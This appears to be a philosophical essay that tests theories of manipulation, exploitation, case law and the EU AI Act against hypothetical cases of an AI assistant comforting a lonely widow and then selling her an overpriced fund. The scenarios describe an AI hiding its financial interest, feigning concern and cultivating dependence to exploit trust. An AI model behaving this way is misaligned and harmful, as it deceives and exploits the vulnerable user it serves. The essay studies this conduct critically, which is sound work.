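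Gorin gives an example, which Cohen discusses, that raises a problem for this theory. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to go on living. James, who will inherit Jacques's money, gives him the best arguments for atheism, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, which he does. James first removes a belief that protected Jacques and then relies on Jacques's own reasoning, which works well. Gorin and Cohen both regard this as manipulation. If the arguments are sound, it is hard to say what mistake James induced, except perhaps a false belief about his motives. A setup move may therefore be manipulative without causing any error about the matter under discussion.

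Noggle's theory also has to specify whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. His 1996 version uses the influencer's own, which is why *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) calls it influencer-centered. If the assistant in OPPORTUNISTIC sincerely thought that the fund suited Dana and that she was right to trust its advice, its request wouldn't be manipulation by those standards, however bad the fund was. Others, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, under which the assistant's sincerity makes no difference.

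According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo thinks that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons for action, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator makes her reasoning serve his own ends rather than bypassing it.

This describes PLANNED well. Dana has a sensible habit of listening to those who have treated her well, and the assistant comforts her in order to turn that habit against her. Renzo's definition doesn't require the interference to come just before the bad decision, so it can begin on the first evening. The theory also applies if the fund is a good one, as long as the assistant gets her to buy it out of gratitude and not because it suits her.

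The encyclopedia objects that "reasons" can mean several things, and the ambiguity matters a great deal when the manipulator has built up the target's trust. Dana has good reason to refuse because the fees are in fact high, but given what she believes, she responds reasonably when an adviser that has been helpful for three weeks tells her to buy. The setup move gave her apparent evidence as well as warm feelings. Renzo's theory covers her case only if some of the reasons that count are ones she doesn't know about.

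Pressure accounts place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but agrees in order to improve his relationship with the doctor. Most supporters of this approach claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

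The comfort doesn't pressure Dana. The request pressures her only if she agrees out of dependence, because she expects to lose something by refusing. It would be a loss mainly because of the three weeks before the request. If she agrees out of trust alone, pressure accounts of manipulation don't cover her case.

### What each theory says about Dana

In the table, the assistant is assumed to hide its interest in the sale and, in PLANNED, its reason for offering comfort. Its intentions are treated like those of a human adviser, and each act is judged as it stood when the assistant performed it. FOUND has only one stage because the request comes on the first evening.

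| Theory | PLANNED: comfort | PLANNED: request | OPPORTUNISTIC: comfort | OPPORTUNISTIC: request | FOUND: request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception or playing on a supposed weakness (Rudinow) | Yes, because the concern is feigned | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if it affects a decision, such as coming back the next evening | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Only if it exploits her loneliness | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
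| Cluster concept (Cohen) | To a large degree | To a very large degree | Slightly, if at all | To a large degree | To a large degree |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interfering with responses to reasons (Renzo) | Yes | Yes, if unknown reasons count | No | Yes, if unknown reasons count | Yes, if unknown reasons count |
| Pressure | No | Only if she fears a cost | No | Only if she fears a cost | Probably not |

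The theories disagree most about whether the comfort in PLANNED is manipulative. On some theories it is, either because the assistant hides or feigns something or because of what the comfort is meant to achieve. Only the pressure account is likely to treat the request in FOUND differently from the other requests, because Dana's fear of losing the assistant takes time to develop. Most of the other verdicts depend on what the assistant intends, but Michael Klenk's view of manipulation as careless influence would not require intent.

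Details that the table leaves out can also matter, such as who brings up the subject. In Cohen's example, David wants to go out with Dina's friend and hopes Dina will bring her to a party, so he truthfully tells Dina that she would meet useful people there. Cohen thinks David manipulates Dina if he volunteers this advice knowing that she is attracted to him, but not if she had asked him whether to go, although the advice is equally good in both cases. By the same reasoning, it could make a difference if Dana asked the assistant where to put her savings. But David's advice was good, so the comparison would count in the assistant's favor only if it recommended a fund that suited her.

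## Whether using a weakness is worse when one has created it

On most theories of manipulation, the assistant's request manipulates Dana in both FOUND and PLANNED, but the two requests may not be equally bad. Philosophers who write about exploitation have long disagreed about whether it matters how the exploited person came to be in a weak position.

### What makes taking advantage wrong

Taking advantage of a weakness isn't always wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out, nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a gap in an opponent's defence. Exploitation needn't leave its victim worse off. A hiker lost in the desert would rather pay $1,000 for some water than die of thirst, but a seller who demands that much is still exploiting her.

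Robert Goodin thinks that exploiters violate a norm of protecting the vulnerable, and that this norm applies whatever made the person vulnerable. On his view, a boss who uses a worker's desperation to cut her wages exploits her whether an injustice or an ordinary recession made her desperate. According to a speech that the ACT Law Society (1996) published, Goodin also holds that our responsibility to protect someone depends strictly on how much we can affect their interests. If so, causing the weakness does not in itself increase a person's responsibility.

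Ruth Sample sees exploitation as a failure of respect. When we deal with people whose basic needs are unmet, their value as human beings gives us a reason to help, but an exploiter sees only a chance to profit. Sample also considers it disrespectful to profit from an injustice that someone has suffered. How someone became vulnerable can therefore matter, but the exploiter needn't have committed the injustice.

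Alan Wertheimer judges a deal by its terms, comparing the price with what the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's poor judgement or difficult situation. The water costs far too much by this standard, no matter how the hiker got lost. The fund's fees are equally excessive in PLANNED and FOUND.

Critics find vulnerability-based accounts of exploitation either too vague or too restrictive. If every need counts, a hungry customer is vulnerable to anyone who sells sandwiches, yet Richard Arneson sees nothing wrong with selling her one at a fair price. If only unmet basic needs count, the critics think the account leaves out a lot of exploitation in intimate relationships, where people who are well fed and housed may give far too much to someone they love. Dana has a home and savings, so an account based on basic needs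 would leave her out too, unless company is a basic need.

### Two rescuers

A man falls off a pier and begins to drown. A passer-by in a boat offers to pull him out for $10,000, and the man agrees. A second case is the same, except that the boatman pushed him in. The boatman has obviously behaved worse in the second case. He may be guilty of worse exploitation, or of the same exploitation plus the separate wrong of pushing the man in.

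Goodin's principle suggests two separate wrongs. The man's life depends equally on each boatman, so both have the same duty to save him, and both breach it by demanding money first. Pushing someone into the sea is also wrong, even if one then rescues them for free.

Hillel Steiner gives the push more importance. He holds that exploitation occurs only when one side gains more, and the other less, than they would have without an earlier injustice. The pusher therefore exploits the man, while the passer-by merely drives a hard bargain. But the exploiter need not have committed the injustice, so a stranger who overcharges a man whom somebody else pushed in also exploits him. Matt Zwolinski objects that a rescuer who demands a stranded traveller's entire wealth exploits him even if the traveller has only his own poor planning to blame.

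The case for two separate wrongs is harder to defend if the boatman knocked the man in by accident and without fault, because there is then no earlier wrong to add. It still seems worse for the boatman to demand money than for the passer-by to do so, because the boatman, more than anyone, owes the man a free rescue. If so, some of the extra wrong must lie in the demand itself. Goodin could reply that the passer-by owes a free rescue too. But if the rescue ruined a $100 net, the passer-by could reasonably ask for the price of a new one, while the boatman could hardly do so.

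If $100 is a fair charge for the passer-by, he overcharges by $9,900. The pusher is entitled to nothing, so he overcharges by $10,000, only about 1 percent more. Almost everything else we blame him for is the push itself. The two boatmen differ much more clearly if each asks for only $100, because the passer-by then does nothing wrong and the pusher still takes money he has no right to. Zwolinski describes a contractor who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The contractor profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone. If he had started the fire himself, charging even the normal price would be outrageous. Having created the weakness seems to affect the exploitation most when the terms would be fair from anyone else.

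Creating the weakness also removes an excuse for using it. A trader who sells generators at inflated prices after a hurricane can say that his customers would be worse off if he had stayed at home. Some philosophers think that such a deal can't be morally worse than no deal, provided both sides gain and consent, nobody else suffers, and the trader had a right to stay away. Most theorists of exploitation doubt this, but the trader has an argument. He loses it if he cut the power lines himself, because his customers would then have been better off without him.

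Dana's case differs from the pier because the comfort did her some good and the fund isn't a way out of her reliance on the assistant. A closer parallel to the pier would be a companion app that talks to Dana for free for three weeks and then, without warning, charges $200 a month to continue. The app is like a ferryman who takes a passenger to an island as a favour and names his price for the return trip once they arrive. The return fare can be exploitative even if the outward trip was a real kindness. The passenger would have much less to complain about if the ferryman had announced the fare before they left the mainland.

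The fund would be just as overpriced coming from any other seller, so its price doesn't make PLANNED a worse exploitation than FOUND, but the seller's knowledge might. Benjamin Ferguson argues that exploiters must gain unfairly and believe, or be at fault for not believing, that the gain wrongs the other person. An adviser who meets Dana for the first time might honestly fail to see how lonely she is, but one who has spent three weeks making her dependent in order to sell to her doesn't have that excuse.

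The company might answer that Dana brought the weakness on herself by choosing to talk to the assistant every night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who deliberately jumps into the sea and immediately regrets it. Many people think that a rescuer may charge her more than they could charge someone who fell in, but only up to a limit. Even if Dana had been that reckless, the company couldn't charge whatever it liked. She also had much less warning than someone jumping off a boat, who can see the water, because trust can grow without anyone deciding to trust.

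### Crises that someone else caused

Politicians often take advantage of a crisis they did not cause. After Hurricane Katrina, the economist Milton Friedman called the disaster both a tragedy and an opportunity to reform New Orleans schools through vouchers. Within 18 months, the city's School Board had gone from running 123 public schools to four, and privately run charter schools had replaced most of the others. Adams and Niker, in *Why Might Vulnerability Make Crisis Politics Morally Distinctive?*, call this "smuggling", because Friedman's proposal partly answered the crisis but mainly served his own agenda.

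They argue that deceiving or emotionally manipulating people is worse during a crisis than in normal times, because people are more vulnerable then. They hold that this is true regardless of the consequences, and that it matters more the worse the crisis is. The view doesn't condemn every use of a crisis. For example, Labour won the British election of 1945 on a wartime mood for radical change, but it used ordinary democratic means.

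On this view, the request in FOUND is already worse than the same request to a contented person with plenty of friends. If only the degree of vulnerability counts, it makes no difference who caused it. Creating a weakness would still matter indirectly. If three weeks of conversation left Dana more vulnerable than she was on the first evening, the request would be worse in the fourth week, and the assistant would have helped to make it worse.

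Manipulating people in a crisis may seem worse only because it succeeds more often and harms them more. Adams and Niker say their point is separate from this, but Katrina is a poor test of it because the victims had so much to lose. A deception that fails would be a better test. If lying to a flood victim seems worse than lying to someone safe at home, even when neither believes the lie, then vulnerability matters apart from the lie's success and the harm it does.

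Some political strategies both use a weakness and deepen it. Adams and Niker use the term "Fear Factor" for deliberately amplifying fears that a crisis has caused. Their example is the talk of weapons of mass destruction used to justify British involvement in the Iraq War after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The public already feared terrorism, and the talk played on that fear to win support for a war. A politician who amplifies fear in this way can't claim merely to have found the public afraid.

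### Louth v Diprose

Courts have also judged people who found one weakness and created another. In *Louth v Diprose* (1992), the High Court of Australia decided whether a woman could keep a house that an infatuated man had bought for her. Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose* sets out the facts and the judgments.

Louis Diprose, a solicitor, met Carol Louth at a party in Launceston, Tasmania, in November 1981. They slept together twice in the first year and never again. He wrote her love poems and proposed, but she refused. In August 1982 she moved to Adelaide, short of money after her marriage broke down. He followed her in February 1983, though at first she didn't want to see him. In July 1983 she rang to say she was depressed, and over lunch she told him she had thought of slashing her wrist. She also told him she didn't want any commitment. In the years that followed he gave her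 jewellery, a television and a washing machine, and paid household bills he found lying around.

Louth was renting a house cheaply from her sister's husband. After he and her sister separated in 1984, he suggested that she might pay more rent or put her name on a housing list, as she couldn't assume she would live there for ever. The trial judge found that she gave Diprose a much more alarming account, saying that she was under pressure to leave and would kill herself if she had to. In May 1985 Diprose bought the house for $58,000 and, at her insistence, put it in her name. They went on much as before until 1988, when he stayed there for a few weeks and they quarrelled. He asked her to transfer the house to him, she refused, and he sued.

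The trial judge, Chief Justice King, found that Diprose was emotionally dependent on Louth and that Louth had "manufactured an atmosphere of crisis" to get the money. He held that the house belonged in equity to Diprose. Louth lost her first appeal by two votes to one and her High Court appeal by six to one.

Diprose alleged *unconscionable conduct*. Justice Deane stated that a court can intervene if one party had a special disability that left the two without any reasonable equality, and if this was evident enough to the other party to make it unfair to obtain or keep the benefit. The stronger party must then show that the deal was fair. The rule does not require the stronger party to have caused the disability, so it could apply to someone who exploits a weakness they found.

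Creation still mattered a great deal in this case. Deane said that Diprose's disability included both his infatuation and his extraordinary vulnerability in the false crisis, when he believed that the woman he loved faced eviction and suicide unless he paid. He said of the disability as a whole that "to a significant extent, she had deliberately created it", and he distinguished this from a case where a man in love simply makes an unwise gift. She had mostly found the infatuation rather than created it, but she did create his belief in the crisis. If the infatuation had been his only vulnerability, Deane might well have let the gift stand.

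Suppose Louth really had been suicidal and facing eviction. Diprose would have been in the same state and just as likely to pay, but Louth would only have told him the truth. Deane's two conditions might still have been met, yet it is much harder to see her as exploiting him. The High Court didn't have to decide that case. It would better test how much weight the law gives to creating a weakness, because the victim's state would be the same in both versions.

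Justice Toohey, who dissented, did not think Louth had manufactured a crisis. She had made her feelings clear and held out no false hopes, and Diprose kept seeking her out. He was a practising solicitor who knew what it meant to give someone a house. Buying it was his idea, and he took plenty of time over it. Toohey accepted that Diprose was emotionally involved with Louth, but not that he was dependent on her in any sense the law recognises. On this reading, Diprose's position was largely his own doing, like that of the person who jumped off the boat.

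The majority's reasoning has weak points. Chief Justice Mason thought the purchase so unwise that only emotional dependence could explain it. That comes close to inferring the weakness from the foolishness of the gift, and by that standard anyone who regretted a large present could claim to have been dependent. Three other judges relied heavily on King having watched both parties give evidence. He had found Louth a calculating witness, and they saw no error that would let them replace his view with their own.

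Feminist scholars have often criticised the decision. According to the University of Queensland, the findings of dependence and manipulation arguably rest on gendered "stock stories", which a feminist rewriting of the judgment rejects. The most likely one is the story of a scheming woman who ruins a lovesick man. If that story influenced whom King believed, the High Court let that influence stand by deferring to him. The same could happen in other cases, because a judge deciding who created a weakness must interpret years of ambiguous behaviour, and a familiar story makes that easier.

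Under this doctrine, a court either upholds a gift or sets it aside. Louth had created part of the weakness, which helped persuade judges to set the gift aside but didn't bring her a heavier penalty.

### Undue influence

A court can also set aside a deal because of *undue influence*, which is about whether the weaker party agreed freely, whereas unconscionable conduct is mainly about how the stronger party behaved. A signature is very weak evidence of free agreement, so courts look at the relationship that led up to it. They presume that the stronger party had influence in some relationships, such as that of solicitor and client, but otherwise the weaker party has to prove it.

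*Thorne v Kennedy*, a 2017 judgment of the High Court of Australia, concerns a wealthy property developer and a woman he met on a website for potential brides. She came to Australia to marry him, had no community there, and relied on him for everything. Shortly before the wedding, he gave her a prenuptial agreement and told her the wedding wouldn't go ahead unless she signed. An independent solicitor advised her not to sign, but she did, and she later signed a second agreement with almost the same terms.

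Advice from an independent lawyer is usually good evidence that someone made an informed choice, and Thorne did understand that the agreement was bad for her. But, as the trial judge pointed out, refusing would have left her without a job, a visa or a home. More information couldn't have helped her much, because her weakness was dependence rather than misplaced trust.

Swaab's *Thorne v Kennedy [2017] HCA 49* reports that an appeal court had upheld the agreements as fair and reasonable, partly because Kennedy had said from the start that his wealth was for his three adult children. The High Court unanimously found unconscionable conduct, and a majority also found undue influence. According to Stacklaw's *Prenup signed on eve of wedding*, the judges remarked that Kennedy knew of Thorne's special disadvantage and that it "had in part been created by him". He had chosen to produce the agreement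 so close to the wedding, though he hadn't caused her to be a foreigner with nowhere to go back to.

A court that looked only at Dana's fourth week might see a recommendation, a full list of fees and a signature. If it asked about undue influence, it would also have to consider the previous three weeks. In OPPORTUNISTIC, those weeks could help her case even though the comfort was sincere, because influence that grew innocently can still be misused. But it is far from certain that a court would treat her relationship with an AI system as one of influence, or would hold that influence against the company that runs the system.

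### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation and exploitation by AI systems. Point (a) covers systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. Point (b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

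Point (b) is about exploiting weaknesses, but it excludes most created ones because the weakness must be "due to" age, a disability or a social or economic situation. Dana relies on the assistant because of three weeks of conversation, not because of any of these. The European Commission treats the list as closed in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025 and don't bind the courts. It says that point (b) doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, but that exploiting loneliness may fall under point (a).

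Two kinds of created vulnerability could still come under point (b). One is a listed condition that the system itself caused. The European Commission accepts that temporary circumstances such as over-indebtedness may count as a specific socio-economic situation. Suppose a chatbot talks a customer into borrowing heavily and then uses her desperation to sell her a worse loan. Her vulnerability is due to her debts, and the wording does not exclude debts that the chatbot caused.

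The other is a new weakness that grew out of a listed one. One of the European Commission's examples for point (b) is a system that simulates human emotions and so creates unhealthy attachment in children, who are especially prone to it because of their age. An 85-year-old with a failing memory who came to rely on the assistant might be able to argue that this reliance arose in the same way. If every created weakness depends on some earlier susceptibility, a lawyer can look for one that is on the list.

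Dana is healthy and middle-aged, and loneliness isn't on the list in point (b), so she probably has to rely on point (a). It requires the system to distort her behaviour by "appreciably impairing" her ability to make an informed decision. PLANNED fits that description because the assistant impairs her judgement itself, by spending three weeks building up unquestioning trust. FOUND fits less well, because grief had affected her judgement before the assistant said anything, and a single request may not have impaired it further unless the request was deceptive. Dana could therefore have less protection in FOUND than in PLANNED.

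Point (b) has no such requirement because, as the European Commission explains, the people it protects already have a reduced capacity to decide. A regulator therefore has more to prove against a system that weakened a healthy adult than against one that exploited a child or a disabled person. On the pier, by contrast, the man who created the danger had less excuse. Lawmakers may have treated the two cases differently for a practical reason, since a person's age is easy to check, while someone has to prove that three weeks of conversation made an adult dependent.

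Two of the guidelines' examples for point (a) come close to Dana's case. In one, the makers of a chatbot design it to use advertisements that exploit users' emotional dependency and push them into significantly harmful financial decisions. In the other, a companion app makes its users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to harms such as suicide. The companion app sells nothing, so a setup move could break the law even without a later request that exploits it, if the harm were serious enough.

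The European Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" broadly, to include manipulative techniques that a system learns in training without anyone intending it to. It excludes incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. Without a request or serious harm, UNWITTING would probably be lawful. In OPPORTUNISTIC, an assistant that misled Dana about its commission could be using a deceptive technique. If it disclosed the commission, a regulator would have to argue that using her trust was manipulative in itself. The Commission's guidelines give that argument some support, since they say that point (a) may cover manipulative practices that exploit weaknesses outside the list.

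Even then, the harm may not be significant. If the fund charges 1.5 percentage points a year more than a cheap one, Dana will have about 26 percent less after twenty years. After a month she has lost almost nothing and may be able to sell. The European Commission treats lasting and cumulative harm as more serious than harm that is easy to reverse, so her loss might or might not count as significant. EU law on unfair commercial practices doesn't require significant harm and might protect her if Article 5 doesn't.

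A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone affected can complain to a national authority. Partly because the fines are so high, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, which makes it harder to apply point (b) to created weaknesses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented, so authorities in two countries might well disagree about a case like Dana's.

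In 2026, an amending regulation added two bans to the eight in Article 5 and rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* reports that they cover apps that produce fake nude images and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither ban covers dependence on a chatbot.

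## Whether later exploitation makes an earlier kind move manipulative

After the sale, Dana may look back over three weeks of conversation and conclude that the assistant was manipulating her all along. She would be right in PLANNED, but in OPPORTUNISTIC the assistant was sincere when it comforted her. People often reinterpret the past this way. Someone who discovers an affair, for example, may say that the whole marriage was a lie. They may have learned something true about the earlier years, or they may be letting the affair change how they see years when nothing was wrong.

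Two more versions of Dana's case help distinguish the possible answers. In ABANDONED, the assistant comforts her in order to sell her the fund, but gives up the plan in the third week and never mentions the fund. In HALFWAY, it comforts her sincerely for ten evenings, forms the plan on the eleventh, keeps the same tone and makes the sale in the fourth week.

### The intention behind the message

On the simplest view, a person's intention when they act determines what kind of act it is. Suppose two people each borrow $1,000 and promise to repay it, but neither does. The first never intended to repay, while the second intended to but changed his mind six months later. The lender loses the same amount either way, but only the first borrower lied to her. The second broke his promise, which is also wrong, but that doesn't mean he was lying when he made it.

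PLANNED is like the lying promise, and OPPORTUNISTIC is like the broken one. In ABANDONED, the early messages are still manipulative, just as a lying promise is still a lie if the borrower later decides to pay. In HALFWAY, only the first ten evenings are innocent.

On this view, people such as a bereavement volunteer sitting with Dana can tell at the time whether they are manipulating someone. If later exploitation were enough to make earlier kindness manipulative, the volunteer couldn't tell, and the answer might depend on what someone else did later. For example, if her kindness restored Dana's trust in people and a swindler exploited that trust next year, her kindness would count as manipulation.

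The view is less convincing when applied to messages one at a time. Suppose one evening in PLANNED, Dana asks for help finding her husband's favourite soup recipe, and the assistant finds it, as it would for anyone. The fund plays no part in that message. But the favour adds to the trust the assistant plans to use, and Dana would probably resent it later as much as the rest.

### One act in two parts

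The recipe is easier to explain if the comfort and the request are parts of one larger act. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man pumping poisoned water into a house to kill the people inside. He is poisoning them by pumping, so the pumping isn't a separate, innocent act. Similarly, the assistant in PLANNED is selling Dana the fund by comforting her, and the recipe is part of the sale if the assistant relies on such favours to win her trust.

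A plan can shape a message even when no one is thinking about it. Jonas Haeg's *Entrapment and Manipulation* treats an intention as a commitment that guides what a person later considers and does. An assistant committed to the sale will look for chances to make it and avoid anything that might spoil it, such as encouraging Dana to call a sister who is careful with money.

ABANDONED is consistent with this view, even though the larger act never happened. A person who turns back halfway across a road was crossing it before they turned back. Similarly, the assistant was manipulating Dana into buying the fund, even though it never got her to buy it.

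OPPORTUNISTIC contains two acts. If a burglar climbs in with a ladder he bought years ago for picking apples, the burglary didn't begin when he bought the ladder. Similarly, the sale in HALFWAY begins on the eleventh evening, when the assistant uses the trust it built honestly over the previous ten.

Someone could object that an act has no natural beginning. A historian writing about Dana's loss might reasonably start with the first message and treat everything up to the sale as one episode, whatever the assistant intended.

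### New descriptions of old events

The philosopher Arthur Danto explained what such a historian is doing by imagining an Ideal Chronicler, who knows about every event as it happens and records it. As *What did Danto show?* explains, the Chronicler could have recorded the defenestration of Prague in 1618, when Protestant nobles threw three men out of a castle window. The Chronicler could not have written that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could yet know that the war would last thirty years. Danto used the term *narrative sentences* for descriptions of an event that refer to later ones. Historians need these sentences, so even a perfect record made at the time would be poor history.

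The sale makes narrative sentences true of Dana's first evening with the assistant. In both OPPORTUNISTIC and PLANNED, that evening was the start of the conversations that led her into a bad investment. This may be much of what she means when she says that the sale has spoiled the earlier weeks, since she can no longer remember them as the start of something good.

But the message itself is the same as before, just as the end of the war in 1648 did not change the fall from the window. We also learn very little about right and wrong from a narrative sentence. If Dana's sister had worried about the conversations, driven over to visit and crashed on the way, the first message would have begun the events that injured her, but nobody would infer that the assistant had attacked the sister.

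"Manipulative" seems closer to "dishonest" than to "fatal". It describes how one person is treating another, and it can apply even when nothing comes of the treatment, as in ABANDONED. Whether a wound is fatal depends on whether the victim later dies of it. If "manipulative" worked that way, the sale could make the first message manipulative.

*What did Danto show?* also distinguishes two reasons why an observer with full information might miss the importance of an event. One is that the importance depends on something that hasn't happened yet, as the length of the war hadn't been settled in 1618. The other is that the observer doesn't understand what is already there. When Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley in 1831, they overlooked the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left all around them, and Darwin only later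 understood what he had seen.

PLANNED is like the valley. A Chronicler who could read intentions would have written on the first evening that the assistant meant to sell Dana a fund. If she learns this in the fourth week, the discovery changes only what she knows about the comfort. OPPORTUNISTIC is more like Prague, because there was no plan on the first evening. In the fourth week, she learns how the comfort turned out.

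Sometimes people know the facts but lack a concept for them. *What did Danto show?* borrows an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who argues that people could not properly describe sexual harassment before the concept existed. Similarly, an adult who first hears the word "grooming" at thirty may see that it describes what a coach was doing twenty years earlier, and that description was true even before they learned the word.

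### Completing a wrong

Haeg's theory gives later events a larger role. It starts from a puzzle about *entrapment*, in which the police encourage someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed, intending to have them arrested and punished. In one example, an undercover officer at a university party poses as a drug dealer and asks a man to deliver drugs to a house down the street. The man refuses at first but gives in when the officer keeps asking. Other officers arrest him when he reaches the house.

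Most people think it would be wrong to punish this man, or at least to punish him fully. But if a real dealer had talked him into it in the same words, we would hold him fully responsible, and as far as he knew, the officer was a real dealer.

Some philosophers answer that when a state helps cause a crime, it loses its standing to condemn the crime, or its right to punish it. Haeg thinks they pay too little attention to the man facing punishment, who can complain that punishment would wrong him, not merely that the state is being inconsistent.

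Haeg thinks the officer manipulates the man by hiding an intention. Moti Gorin holds that people should not hide intentions that matter to the person they are dealing with. Haeg finds this too broad, because a man can invent an excuse to get his partner to the spot where he plans to propose, and so hide an intention that matters a great deal to her, without wronging her. Haeg thinks the rule applies at least when the hidden intention is for something bad to happen to the other person. This kind of manipulation needn't reduce the target's responsibility, so the man at the party can be fully to blame for his crime and still have a complaint.

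Haeg argues that when an act is wrong partly because it aims at some outcome, it becomes a graver wrong if that outcome comes about. The officer at the party was aiming at the man's punishment, so punishing the man would make the officer's wrong graver. By contrast, an officer who wrongly drives through a red light isn't aiming to get anyone fined, so the state can still fine a driver who copies him.

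Haeg supports this with an example about an enchanted treasure that opens only for human blood. A woman kidnaps a man and draws his blood, and we arrive too late to stop her but can still keep her from reaching the treasure. He thinks we have a reason to do so for the victim's sake, since it is worse for the victim if she succeeds in using him than if she fails. In the same way, punishing the man at the party would complete what the officer began, so the state has a duty not to punish him. Other considerations can outweigh this duty, for example if the crime badly hurt an innocent person.

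The duty can also bind someone who had no part in the original wrong. In Haeg's Treaty case, two states agree that each will punish its own citizens for crimes they commit in the other. State B entraps several people, including a citizen of State A, without State A's knowledge. State A hasn't encouraged any crime, so it hasn't compromised its standing or its right to punish. Haeg still thinks it shouldn't punish its citizen, because that would complete State B's wrong. The duty is strictest for whoever began the wrong, but it applies to anyone whose action would bring about the intended result.

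In PLANNED, the assistant wrongs Dana from the first evening because its comfort hides an intention that is bad for her, and the sale makes that wrong worse. Treaty suggests that if the assistant instead passed her to a separate sales agent that didn't know why she was so trusting, the agent, by selling her the fund, would complete a wrong it didn't begin. This doesn't settle how much blame the agent would deserve.

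In OPPORTUNISTIC there is no earlier wrong to complete. In another of Haeg's cases, an officer encourages a man to start an illegal fight, purely so that he can arrest the man's opponent, and a second officer then arrests both fighters. Although the first officer's incitement led to the man's arrest, Haeg denies that this was entrapment, because the officer wasn't trying to get the man he incited arrested. By the same reasoning, sincere comfort that happens to lead to an exploitative sale was not a step towards exploitation. Haeg's theory allows a later act to make an earlier wrong worse, but not to make an innocent act wrong.

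A critic might say that the earlier wrong stays as bad as it was, and that the sale is a second wrong. On this view, the kidnapper wrongs her victim once by taking his blood and again by using it. The Treaty case is harder to describe this way, because State A would be punishing a guilty man under a fair agreement, and it is hard to explain what is wrong with that without mentioning what State B did. But the case will persuade only those who share Haeg's judgement about it. Someone who thinks State A may punish its citizen can keep the two wrongs separate.

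### The four answers compared

The table shows whether each view would count the early comfort as manipulative.

| View | PLANNED | OPPORTUNISTIC | ABANDONED | HALFWAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention settles it at the time | Yes | No | Yes | Only from the eleventh evening |
| Comfort and request are one act | Yes, as part of the sale | No | Yes, as part of a sale that never happened | Only from the eleventh evening |
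| Later events add new descriptions | Yes, because of the plan and not the sale | No, though it became the start of a sale | Yes, because of the plan | Only from the eleventh evening, though the first evening also became the start of a sale |
| The request completes a wrong | Yes, and the sale makes it graver | No | Yes, but the wrong stays incomplete | Only from the eleventh evening, and the sale makes it graver |

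None of the views gives a reason to condemn the comfort in OPPORTUNISTIC. The best argument for condemning it is probably that the assistant turns its earlier kindness into a means to the sale when it exploits Dana's trust. This argument avoids the problem of the swindler and the volunteer, because it allows only the one who gave the comfort to change its character. But using the kindness this way in the fourth week shows how the assistant regards it then, not why it comforted Dana earlier. The burglar also turns his ladder into a means to the burglary, but his trip to the shop was still innocent.

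### Two comforters

Suppose two volunteers each spend three weeks comforting a widow. Both are sincere, and they say the same things. In the fourth week, a fund manager offers one of them a commission for selling the widow an investment, and she accepts and makes the sale. Nobody approaches the other volunteer, who would have accepted just as readily.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called it *moral luck* when our judgment of people depends on things they can't control. In one of Nagel's examples, a man who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have lived a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. The volunteers also differ only in what their circumstances tempted them to do.

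If people deserve blame only for what they can control, the two volunteers seem equally bad, since each was ready to betray a grieving woman. Others will say that the one who made the sale deserves more blame because she went through with it. Neither view implies that the first three weeks were manipulative. The volunteer who received no offer manipulated nobody, and the other volunteer gave exactly the same kind of comfort. It would be strange if an unexpected phone call in the fourth week made one of them a manipulator in the first week.

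Being ready to exploit someone is different from having a conditional plan to do so. Haeg discusses a carjacker who intends to shoot the driver only if she resists. Following the philosopher Gideon Yaffe, he suggests looking at how that intention shaped the carjacker's preparations. A carjacker who expected resistance, checked that the gun was loaded and bought supplies to clean up the blood was thinking much like someone who intended to shoot whether or not she resisted. If a volunteer kept steering the conversation towards the widow's savings in case an offer came, the comfort she gave would be close to PLANNED. If the possibility of an offer never affected anything she said, it would be OPPORTUNISTIC. A trained system might be just as ready to exploit someone without having anything that deserves to be called a plan.

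Luck also affects people who have a plan. Suppose two advisers each comfort a widow in order to sell to her, but one falls ill the day before he was going to ask her to buy. On Haeg's view, the adviser who makes the sale has wronged his client more gravely, although the other did nothing to deserve credit. This is easier to accept if we separate how badly the victim was wronged from how much the wrongdoer is to blame. The two advisers may be equally to blame, even though only one client is owed her money back. Haeg's argument about punishment depends only on the claim about how badly the victim was wronged.

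### Grooming before and after the fact

Sexual grooming is the hardest real case, because the early behaviour is often indistinguishable from kindness and the later abuse is among the worst things people do. Abusers win the trust of a child, and often of the child's family, with attention, gifts and help.

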